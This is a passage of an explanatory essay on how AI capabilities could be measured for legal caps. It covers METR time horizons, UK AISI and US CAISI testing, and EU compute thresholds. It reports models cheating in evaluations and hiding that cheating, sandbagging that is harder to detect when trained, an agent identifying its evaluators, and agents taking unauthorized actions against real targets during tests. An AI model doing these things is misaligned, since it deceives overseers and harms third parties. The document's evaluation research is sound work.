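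If the law had set a cap of 40 hours, Sol would have been legal under METR's usual rule and illegal under either alternative, so the law would have to specify how to score cheating. METR's rule makes sense when companies want high scores, because it gives them no credit for work their models did not do. Under a cap, a company would benefit from every run that METR marked as a failure, and a model that cheated constantly could stay below the limit however capable it was. Counting those runs as successes is no better, since a model that finds the answer key has not shown that it could do the task. The sound remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again, which takes time and may reveal another loophole.

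Models may also fail on purpose. METR wrote in its progress report that it had improved the automated monitors it uses to catch cheating and deliberate underperformance.

### The November 2026 update

METR responded to saturation mainly by writing harder tasks. The November suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite. On the new tasks with checkable answers, Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. They also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks.

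A doubling every 3.6 months is roughly a tenfold increase each year. When METR introduced the measure, it reported a doubling time of about seven months over the previous six years, and analysts using more recent data had since estimated about four. Epoch's index implies a similar rate. When Epoch launched the index, it found that a five-point increase corresponded to one doubling of the horizon. If that relationship holds, 14 points a year implies a doubling about every 4.3 months.

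The new results also make the higher figures for Sol, 71 and 270 hours, look implausible. Five months later, the best public models reached only 27 hours on a suite with longer tasks. The comparison is loose because the suites differ, but it supports METR's usual way of scoring cheating, at least for a model whose developer wanted it to do well.

Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week. That is generous, since 27 hours is under three and a half eight-hour days. Faisal also notes that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, which is a more important limitation. It is hard to avoid because timing people is expensive. Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of work, and METR would have to pay for failed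 attempts too. But the time horizon was appealing because it was based on measured human times, and at the frontier it now depends mainly on someone's judgment of how long a task should take.

Alongside the time horizon, Kinniment and colleagues report a second index, MCI, which has its own statistical model. A second measure is useful because the time horizon depends so heavily on estimated times, but the two indexes are not independent checks if they share tasks.

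The update's other important finding is that models still do poorly at some work that a computer cannot score. In one test, METR asked models to design new evaluations that its researchers could use. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal reports some progress on evaluation design, where METR graded Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" after grading every model "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

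METR has only a few judgment tasks, so it is hard to say how quickly the gap is closing. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are much harder to study and especially to quantify. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

METR was also studying AI research inside Anthropic that autumn. The time horizon covers the coding part of AI research well, but METR has only a few tests of how well AI chooses which experiments are worth running, and no trend for that skill.

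### What the reanalyses found

METR publishes its data, so outsiders can repeat the calculation with different assumptions. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, reanalyzed the results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. They replaced the straight line implied by that assumption with a spline, a curve that can bend to fit the data. They tested both on groups of related tasks they had left out of the fit, and the spline predicted success better on all 12 of their measures.

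The curve is close to straight over most of its length but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, a task that takes a person ten times as long is hardly any harder for an AI. Raising an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart. This is an example of the unequal steps that Lewis objects to in every scale of AI capability.

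How people spend their time may be part of the explanation. Witkin points to an appendix in which METR described watching recordings of 50 human attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer, which lengthened the tasks without making them harder.

The flat stretch mainly affects models from the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models in the data, the old and new methods give nearly the same result, and Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential trend. For the future, they worry that nobody knows the shape of the curve beyond about a day. If tasks of 30 to 300 hours turn out to be about equally hard for AI, a modest improvement could raise a model's horizon from 30 hours to 300. A rule that allowed the horizon to double only once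 a year would forbid that improvement but permit a much larger one where the curve is steep.

Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each model's general ability on METR's tasks without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart therefore seems to record ability on these tasks well, though its labels in hours are somewhat misleading in places. A cap that only needs to rank models could use the ability scores instead.

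*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), examines METR's figures for how long people take to complete the tasks. METR treats each time as exact, even when it rests on two or three people or on an estimate. Including that uncertainty widened the intervals for the models' horizons by only 14%. METR also ignores people who tried a task and failed. Taking them into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because those people would have needed longer to finish. An error that affected every task in the same direction could have a larger effect. If it were as large as the typical difference between two people, it would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to a little over four months of progress.

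The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope, so forecasters can have a reliable growth rate even when the horizons themselves are inaccurate. Whether that inaccuracy matters for a legal limit depends on how officials chose the limit. An error common to all models would cancel out if officials found that a model with a 30-hour horizon was dangerous and set the limit just below that. If they instead chose 40 hours because it is the length of a typical work week, the error would make the limit too strict or too lenient.

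Errors that differ between short and long tasks are more troublesome, and the critics disagree about whether they make progress look too slow or too fast. ErnestScribbler worries that METR may have assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and progress look slower than it is. Witkin thinks the long tasks may look too long, because a specialist would finish them much sooner than the generalists METR hired. Real progress would then be slower than the chart shows. More data on who attempted which task could help settle the question, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for it.

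METR found that an exponential fitted its original data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But when Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable trend models to the data from the expanded suite, they described the past about equally well and disagreed strongly about the future. Moss also argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten, which is a good reason not to base a law on them until METR fits that part of the curve separately.

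### How well the tasks represent real work

The most common complaint about the time horizon is that the tasks are too tidy. Witkin quotes METR's own list of how they differ from ordinary work: a program can score every task, no other agents compete or cooperate, resources are seldom tight, a single mistake rarely ruins the result, and little changes unless the agent changes it. METR rated the longer tasks for "messiness", and in the original paper no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. It is weak evidence of what current models can do, because the models tested were from early 2025, but it shows that the choice of tasks made a large difference.

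Witkin also argues that METR timed the wrong people. Most of them came through its employees' professional networks, and METR paid them by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly. Bonuses for success and speed partly offset this, though only the fastest person on each task earned the speed bonus. More seriously, when METR tried some problems from its own code, its engineers finished them 5 to 18 times faster than the outsiders. At the current pace, AI takes 8 to 15 months to progress by that factor. Contamination is also a concern because about a third of the tasks in the full HCAST set have public solutions that models may have seen in training.

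METR concedes much of this on its method page. It says that its times probably overestimate how long an expert would need, and that a two-hour task is one that would take two hours for a new hire or freelancer with no background on the project. It also says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. In follow-up work, METR found that agents perform substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole than when an automatic test scores it. METR also found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels.

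The original paper also argued that the trend would still lead to AI completing week-long tasks within a decade even if every measurement were wrong by a factor of ten. At the current doubling time, a tenfold error shifts the forecast by 12 months.

Nguyen and Fithian found that human time is a good predictor of how hard METR's tasks are for AI, which it could not be if the times were mostly noise, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that the graph is beyond saving. But Nguyen and Fithian also point out that METR found only a weak relation between human time and AI success on questions about videos, and that another group found the same for a broad range of paid work. Extending the time horizon to a new field therefore requires first checking that longer tasks in that field are harder for AI.

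Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap using figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal work. At 80% reliability, Naam puts the horizon for real tasks at 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The comparison is rough, because Naam derived the METR estimates from ECI scores and used the 80% level, where METR's method is weakest. But the direction of the gap is believable, because OpenAI itself reported in November that its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign them than on the kind in METR's original suite.

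A law meant to ban AI that can do a week of an experienced researcher's work would probably take effect too early if it set the limit at one week on METR's scale. The same limit might be much more accurate for a week of hacking. A program can check whether an intruder got into a system, so reinforcement learning can train a model to hack. Real targets may have defenders who respond, which METR's mostly static tasks leave out, but success is as easy to check as in any of METR's tests.

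## How national AI security institutes test for dangerous abilities

Some of the most detailed tests that governments have published are also about hacking. Many of them come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. In *Our 2025 year in review*, AISI's director, Beaumont (2025), linked the change of name to a clearer and more focused remit. AISI tests whether models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological misuse, and whether they could copy themselves to other computers or do AI research. It also studies how well companies' safeguards hold up and how AI affects its users.

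AISI does not combine its results into one score. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that AISI had until then shared results mainly within government and with AI companies. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the tests can inform policy and help companies decide about releases, and it favors regulation based on how people use AI over rigid rules for everyone. Tests used to warn officials can be less precise than tests used to enforce a cap, because a warning can be useful even if nobody knows its exact margin of error.

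### From exam questions to the laboratory

AISI's simplest biology and chemistry tests are two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, people with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the biology experts in early 2024. By late 2025 the best model's biology score was 60% higher than theirs, or about 61%.

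A model that does well on such questions may still be a poor guide to laboratory work, so AISI also has models write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. An AI grader scores each protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means the protocol lacks at least one essential component. AISI tried some of the protocols in a laboratory to check the grader's scores. Models first wrote workable protocols in late 2024.

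An uplift study measures the danger more directly by comparing people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a workable one were 4.7 times as high for those with a frontier model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the difference in success rates depends on how often the internet group succeeded. If 10% of that group had succeeded, the AI group's success rate would have been about 34% (interval 24% to 47%). If only 1% had succeeded, the AI group's rate would have been less than 5%.

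A parliament could write a limit in these terms, for example by banning any model that lets more than a third of novices complete a key step. It would have to set the limit as a success rate, because the same odds ratio can describe a large danger or a small one. Novices' success rates are far more meaningful than benchmark scores, but measuring them is slow because each new model needs new volunteers. People who have done the task once are no longer novices. AISI says that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, but it has not published their success rates.

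AISI tests safeguards separately. Its experts found a way around them in every system they tried, but the effort required varied widely. For two leading models released six months apart, getting past the safeguards against biological misuse took 10 minutes in one case and more than 7 hours in the other. Anyone writing a cap would have to decide whether safeguards count. They matter much more for a ban on release, since most users would have to get past them, than for a ban on building, since the developer's staff or a thief with a copy of the model could run it without them.

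### AISI's estimates of the rate of progress

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on two years of tests of more than 30 frontier systems. Its headline estimate was that the length of hacking tasks models can complete half the time was doubling roughly every eight months. AISI used METR's method to calculate this. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that take a person an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed more than 40%. On simplified versions of the steps a model would need to copy itself across the internet, the best success rate rose from under 5% to over 60%.

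AISI did not name the models in its charts, and it withheld details of the riskiest tasks to prevent misuse. That is sensible, but it means outsiders cannot repeat the analysis the way Nguyen and Fithian did with METR's data. A company would want to repeat it if AISI's results put the company over a legal limit.

The report does explain how AISI calculates statistical error. AISI usually runs each task ten times, works out the model's success rate on each task, and then computes

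standard error = s / √n,

where s is the standard deviation of those success rates and n is the number of tasks. Suppose a model always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. With 70 tasks, the standard error is about 6 percentage points. With eight tasks, it is about 18. AISI's comparison of open-weight and closed models, published in July 2026, used 70 hacking tasks, of which only eight were at expert level. As with METR's suite, more runs of the same tasks would have helped much less than new tasks. The expert tasks are the ones a limit would probably depend on, and they are also the hardest to write.

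AISI planned regular editions of the report, but its blog listed no second edition by late October 2026. Its later figures come from posts on narrower subjects. In May 2026, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave a doubling time of 4.7 months, down from the December figure of eight months. AISI had calculated the new figure internally in February, so anyone who had planned around the December figure was using a rate that AISI had replaced within about two months. Task length grows by a factor of 2.8 in a year at the old rate and by a factor of almost 6 at the new one.

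The choice of starting date may explain part of the change. The chart behind the eight-month figure begins in early 2023, while the new estimate covers only the period since reasoning models appeared in late 2024. The security research firm Lyptus Research found a similar difference within a single study, with a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI's new estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, so it does not depend on a single release. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results for the same period.

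Then the test ran out of hard tasks, as METR's had. The longest task in AISI's set takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 always solved five, and solved the sixth when AISI let it work longer. Both models were well above the 4.7-month trend, but AISI could not tell how far above, or whether a faster trend had begun.

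AISI had made the test harder by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The limit makes old and new models comparable but understates what the new ones can do. Without it, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising such limits changes both the measured ability of models and how fast the frontier seems to move. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that higher limits raised success rates by up to 25% across seven benchmarks and that newer models gained the most. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security firm Irregular, recommends high limits for this reason.

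A legal limit would therefore have to state a token budget. If parliament set that budget at 2.5 million tokens, Halden's model could pass, and a customer could then give it 100 million. A very high budget would make the law harder to evade, but computing keeps getting cheaper, so even that budget may be ordinary a year later.

Test results depend on elicitation, or how well testers draw out a model's abilities, as well as on budget. AISI's staff spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions they gave one leading model, and its success rate on a set of practice hacking tasks rose by almost 10 percentage points. Their best setup also matched the performance of an unoptimized one while using about 13% as many tokens. AISI says it may generally underestimate what models can do, partly because it often cannot train them further and does not always build tools tailored to each one.

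### Simulated company networks

Most of AISI's hacking tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find a hidden string of characters by exploiting a weakness in a computer system. These are easy to score, but each one tests a single skill. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that they also lack realism and seldom include defenders' monitoring, so AISI began building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must attack from beginning to end.

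"The Last Ones" is a cyber range with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack.

| Reported | Range | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
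| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten runs provide little evidence about small differences. Two equally capable models would quite often score 3 and 6 out of 10, so the newer version of Mythos Preview may not be better at The Last Ones. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment and that no model had completed before, which is better evidence of an improvement. If the improvement is real, a regulator who tests one version of a model can't assume the result applies to the next version with the same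 name.

The early ranges were easy to attack because they had planted weaknesses, no active defenders, and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI said in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system, and began building harder tests.

Zero Energy was the hardest range. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI took five months to design, build and secure it. The American security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research and follows many recommended security practices. The designers did not deliberately leave a way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI told the agents to take administrative control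 of the research part of the network and gave them no further guidance.

Constantin reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before OpenAI had released it. The model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models did original security research during their runs and built some of their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

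*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several conditions from AISI's technical report that made the job easier than a real attack would be. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network's machines had automatic protection, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion. One Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation. Unlike most companies' networks, the network was small and used no cloud services. A configuration error also gave the agents a better starting position than intended. But a larger budget, better tools or a human partner could all have improved the agents' results.

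These conditions matter more for what the test implies about real companies than for the comparison between models, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantages and still failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs. If the runs were independent, one can be 95% confident that its success rate under those conditions is at least 78%.

Even so, Zero Energy is a poor scale. Its slope in Epoch AI's formula seems very steep, since one model always failed and the next two always succeeded. Such a test can show that a model has crossed a threshold, but it gives little warning that the model is close. The Last Ones could have given regulators more warning of the first complete attack, because AISI counted the steps each model completed. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished the test but completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, and the first version of Mythos Preview completed 22.

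AISI's staff had expected the Zero Energy range to remain a useful test for much longer, its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, as Constantin reports. Models made it obsolete the first time it was used. Twelve runs at the median price come to about $2,000, far less than the cost of five months of specialists' work. Most of the cost of testing for dangerous abilities comes from building the tests.

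### When the agent breaks the rules

AISI, like METR, has found models cheating in its evaluations. The share of runs in its hacking evaluations that contained an attempt to cheat ranged from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes models that searched the internet for solutions or attacked the testing system instead of the target. More capable models did not cheat more often, which suggests that cheating depends a lot on how a company trains its models.

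AISI found that asking models about their cheating did not work, because they did not reliably admit to it and described it as wrong less than half the time. Reading their written reasoning was not enough either, because they often left the cheating out. AISI's staff therefore review transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result. They believe that no undetected cheating has inflated a published result, but they cannot be certain. Transcripts also help staff catch results that are too low. As AISI explains in its account of transcript analysis, a bug in the test can stop a capable agent from succeeding, and a pass rate alone would not reveal it.

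Under a cap, evaluators would worry more about models that fail tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts for signs of models planning to do badly and found none, although a few models noticed they were being tested and behaved differently. This is reassuring about models that nobody has told or trained to sandbag, but Halden could train its model to do so. AISI found that models can sandbag when told to, and that this is harder to detect when a developer has trained the model to imitate a weaker one. Its detectors worked best on small models and simple tasks, and were less accurate with a larger model doing a complex task with tools.

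Halden's model would also need to recognize the official test, which may not be difficult. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in a closed-off environment on its research platform had worked out AISI's name and the identity of one of the people running the system, despite countermeasures.

Testing can also be dangerous. In one exercise, AISI compared an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. It gave the agents internet access, as a human attacker would have, and turned off the companies' filters against hacking. AISI later disclosed in an incident report that agents had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations during a 2026 cyber evaluation. A follow-up in October examined why one of the models, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software the target relies on. AISI has since tightened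 the security of its tests.

Evaluators could avoid most of this risk by cutting off the internet, but they would then be testing a weaker attacker than the model would be with internet access. Realistic tests become harder to contain as models become more capable, and lawmakers who require them would have to decide who is responsible if an agent escapes the test environment.

### The US center and the lag of Chinese models

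The American counterpart to AISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It makes voluntary agreements with companies, tests for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and assesses foreign AI systems.

The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together, and by the end of that year had jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. For the hacking part of the o1 test, US AISI (2024) used Cybench, a public collection of capture-the-flag challenges, and reviewed transcripts of the runs. Anyone can repeat a test that uses public challenges, but it has the same weaknesses as any public benchmark.

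CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek, published in September 2025, covered 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them, with the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking. CAISI also found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their work. That result is useful to a customer, but it measures how easily an outsider can hijack a model rather than how much the model can do, and a cap on capability would have to keep the two separate.

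In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two publicly downloadable Chinese models with earlier models of similar ability to measure how many months behind they were. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the capture-the-flag tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, but on the ranges it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier.

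The problem is clearer with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, putting it five months behind. On The Last Ones, it fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was not the leading model in hacking even then. So hacking isn't a single ability, and a law that named it as the dangerous field would still have to choose a test. AISI places less weight on the range results because they rest on only a few networks. It also can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

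In July 2026, AISI and CAISI published a joint preliminary assessment that found Moonshot's Kimi K3 behind the leading closed American models in hacking. Epoch AI's general index put it four or five months behind. The lag shows how long a cap that binds only American companies could keep an ability out of general circulation. AISI measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so that period has shortened. Price adds little protection, since AISI estimated that a full-length run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

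Guidance from researchers at NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Repeating the test many times can measure accuracy on the benchmark almost exactly, but does little to show how the model would do on other questions. Legislators would normally care about the wider population, for which the margin of error is larger. AISI's formula is a simple way to estimate that margin if the tasks are roughly a random sample. They seldom are, because testers write them by hand and often write several of the same kind.

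### What the international network has produced

A treaty would require governments to get the same result when they test the same model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science works on this problem. It began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes, and its founding members included Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the European Union. Beaumont says its 2025 name change reflected a commitment to rigorous measurement.

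In July 2025 the network published its joint test of AI agents. Singapore's institute led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK's led the part on hacking. The members tested a mix of open and closed models on tasks from public benchmarks. They focused more on problems with the method than on the models' scores. According to AISI, earlier joint exercises had found that small changes in method can greatly affect results.

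That finding is more useful to treaty negotiators than a ranking of models would have been. If friendly institutes can get different scores because one allowed more attempts or worded the instructions differently, rivals will often disagree even when neither is cheating. The network's members have since met again, including in Seoul in 2026, to work on agreed practices and list open questions. A treaty could require its members to use the same procedure, but it would need a way to update that procedure as models changed, and a member that expected to lose from an update would have a reason to block it.

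Most of the original test design described here is British or American. Singapore has helped lead the joint exercises, and AISI has partnerships with the Australian, Canadian and French institutes and a joint statement with Germany. These partnerships help smaller institutes take part without building everything themselves. But if every government relies on British and American tests, the results are not independent, and countries outside the group may not trust them.

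### Whether a cap needs a general level

All these institutes mostly test whether a model can do specific harmful things. To compare the general capability of open and closed models, AISI used other organizations' scales. The gap was four months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and eight months on METR's time horizon. AISI also warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results. A law that limited general capability to "level 100" could not use a score from any of AISI's tests.

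But legislators may not need such a number. The parliament that banned systems above level 100 was worried about amateurs with biological weapons and about AI research done without people. It could instead have banned systems that fail a test for either danger. The threshold would then have a clear meaning, and the country would not lose a harmless model that was excellent at tax law. Domain tests would also catch a specialized virology model that a general index might miss.

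OpenAI already uses a threshold of this kind. Under its safety policy, OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. AISI said that its Zero Energy results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. People could still argue about whether a simulated network without defenders is a hardened target, but security experts understand that question. It is hard to see how anyone could argue in the same way about whether a score of 160 on Epoch AI's index is dangerous.

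Domain tests may work as a rough cap on general ability, because abilities tend to rise together. A model that exceeds a limit on hacking ability is probably advanced in other ways too, so a law with several such limits would stop many of the models that a general cap would. The connection is loose, however. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, so one benchmark typically accounts for a little under half of the variation in another.

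Developers can also deliberately weaken the connection between a model's dangerous abilities and its other abilities. In October 2026, AISI reported that removing hazardous data before training limited the dangerous abilities of open-weight protein models without much harm to their other abilities, although further training could undo some of the effect. A company that does this well complies with a law against biological weapons while keeping the capability that matters to someone who wants to delay superintelligence.

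Another objection is that a list of dangerous abilities is always out of date. AISI published a new evaluation of unauthorized supply-chain attacks in September 2026, after agents in its own tests had taken unauthorized action against real targets. Someone had to see the problem before anyone wrote the test, so domain tests cannot cover the unlisted dangers that a general cap would.

The institutes' tests also come too late to enforce a ban on building dangerous models, because they measure models that are finished or close to release. AISI says that its trends are not a forecast. A step count or a time horizon can suggest that a limit is near, but it cannot show whether a particular training run will cross it.

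A legislature concerned with misuse by people would do better with domain tests than with a general index. The case for domain tests is weaker for the danger that most concerns supporters of pacing, which is AI that takes over its own improvement. AI research could be treated as a domain too, and AISI does test simplified AI research tasks. But research also takes judgment about which experiments are worth running, and METR has only a few tests of that. Without a convincing test of AI research, a law against self-improving AI would have to rely on a general measure or on how much of a company's research its models already do.

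## How the EU AI Office uses training compute as a legal threshold

The European Union already regulates AI by a general measure, training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and could have large effects across the European market or society. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office.

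The threshold triggers extra duties but does not forbid any model. A company may train one with 10^27 FLOP and sell it in Europe if it carries out those duties.

### What a company must do above the threshold

The EU AI Act uses training compute as evidence of a model's capabilities. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model belongs in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators are supposed to evaluate with suitable tools, including benchmarks. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have these capabilities unless its developer shows otherwise.

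The Act defines high-impact capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that this level will change as models improve. A relative standard makes sense for deciding who deserves the most scrutiny, but it couldn't serve as a cap, because the most advanced model always meets it, even if it is harmless.

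Companies have to report early. If Halden, the imaginary company from earlier, plans a large model, the Commission expects it to estimate the total compute before the main pretraining run. If the estimate is above the threshold, Halden must notify the Commission within two weeks, give the figure to two significant digits and explain how it got it. If the estimate is below, Halden must keep counting during and after training, because its later work on the same model adds to the total.

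Halden may argue in its notification that its model is an exception. It bears the burden of proof, and it can offer benchmark scores or, for an unfinished model, forecasts of those scores based on scaling laws. Companies can therefore already use predictions of capability as evidence under European law, though the guidelines set no standard for how accurate the predictions must be. Promising good safeguards doesn't help, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage systemic risk, not as evidence that there is none. The duties apply while the Commission considers the argument.

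The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold. The criteria it must consider are in Annex XIII of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, and include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, benchmark results and how many people use the model. A panel of independent scientists can prompt a designation by sending an alert if a simple majority of its members approve, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Six months after a designation, the company can ask the Commission to reconsider if the company has new reasons.

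In principle, designation could cover the specialized models that a general index misses. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) finds that ESM3, a protein model, meets many of the Act's criteria for systemic risk. But the Commission can only designate a general-purpose model, and the Act does not specify whether a model that is versatile within biology qualifies. The guidelines suggest that it does not. Under them, a model usually counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text, and a weather model is given as an example that does not qualify. The Commission can make exceptions, but the developer of a powerful virology model would have a reasonable argument that the rules don't apply to it.

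A company with a systemic-risk model must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how to do this. Its safety chapter focuses on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. According to *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), the Code separates capabilities (what a model can do) from propensities (what it tends to do) and lists examples of each for companies to evaluate.

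The closest thing to a cap in the Code is companies' promise to define levels of risk in advance and to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Each company decides which risks are acceptable, so two companies could reach different decisions about equally capable models.

The Commission mainly checks whether companies that sign the Code follow it, and may reduce fines for those that do. A company that doesn't sign has to explain how its own measures satisfy the law and can expect more requests for information. The Code relies on external evaluators, and the Commission has been consulting experts on what qualifications they should have. Its guidelines accept that these evaluators may use inconsistent methods at first. AISI's joint exercises with other institutes suggest that such inconsistencies could change the results quite a lot.

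### Estimating a model's training compute

For a standard language model, the Commission's guidelines give the approximation

training compute ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

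Suppose Halden plans a model with 150 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data. The formula gives 6 × (1.5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold.

The guidelines also offer a second, hardware-based method, which multiplies the number of chips by the time they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they reach. If Halden has 10,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations per second, and they run at 40% of that speed for 26 days, the total is again about 9 × 10^24 operations. An inspector with the electricity bills and chip records could check the figure without knowing anything about the model's design.

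But the simple formula covers only one round of training. Halden might next have the model write 5 trillion tokens of training text and train on the best tenth. The Commission counts the compute used to generate all the private text, including what Halden discards.

| Stage | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 10 trillion tokens | 6 × P × D | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Writing 5 trillion tokens of practice material | 2 × P × D | 1.5 × 10^24 |
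| Training on the best 0.5 trillion | 6 × P × D | 0.45 × 10^24 |
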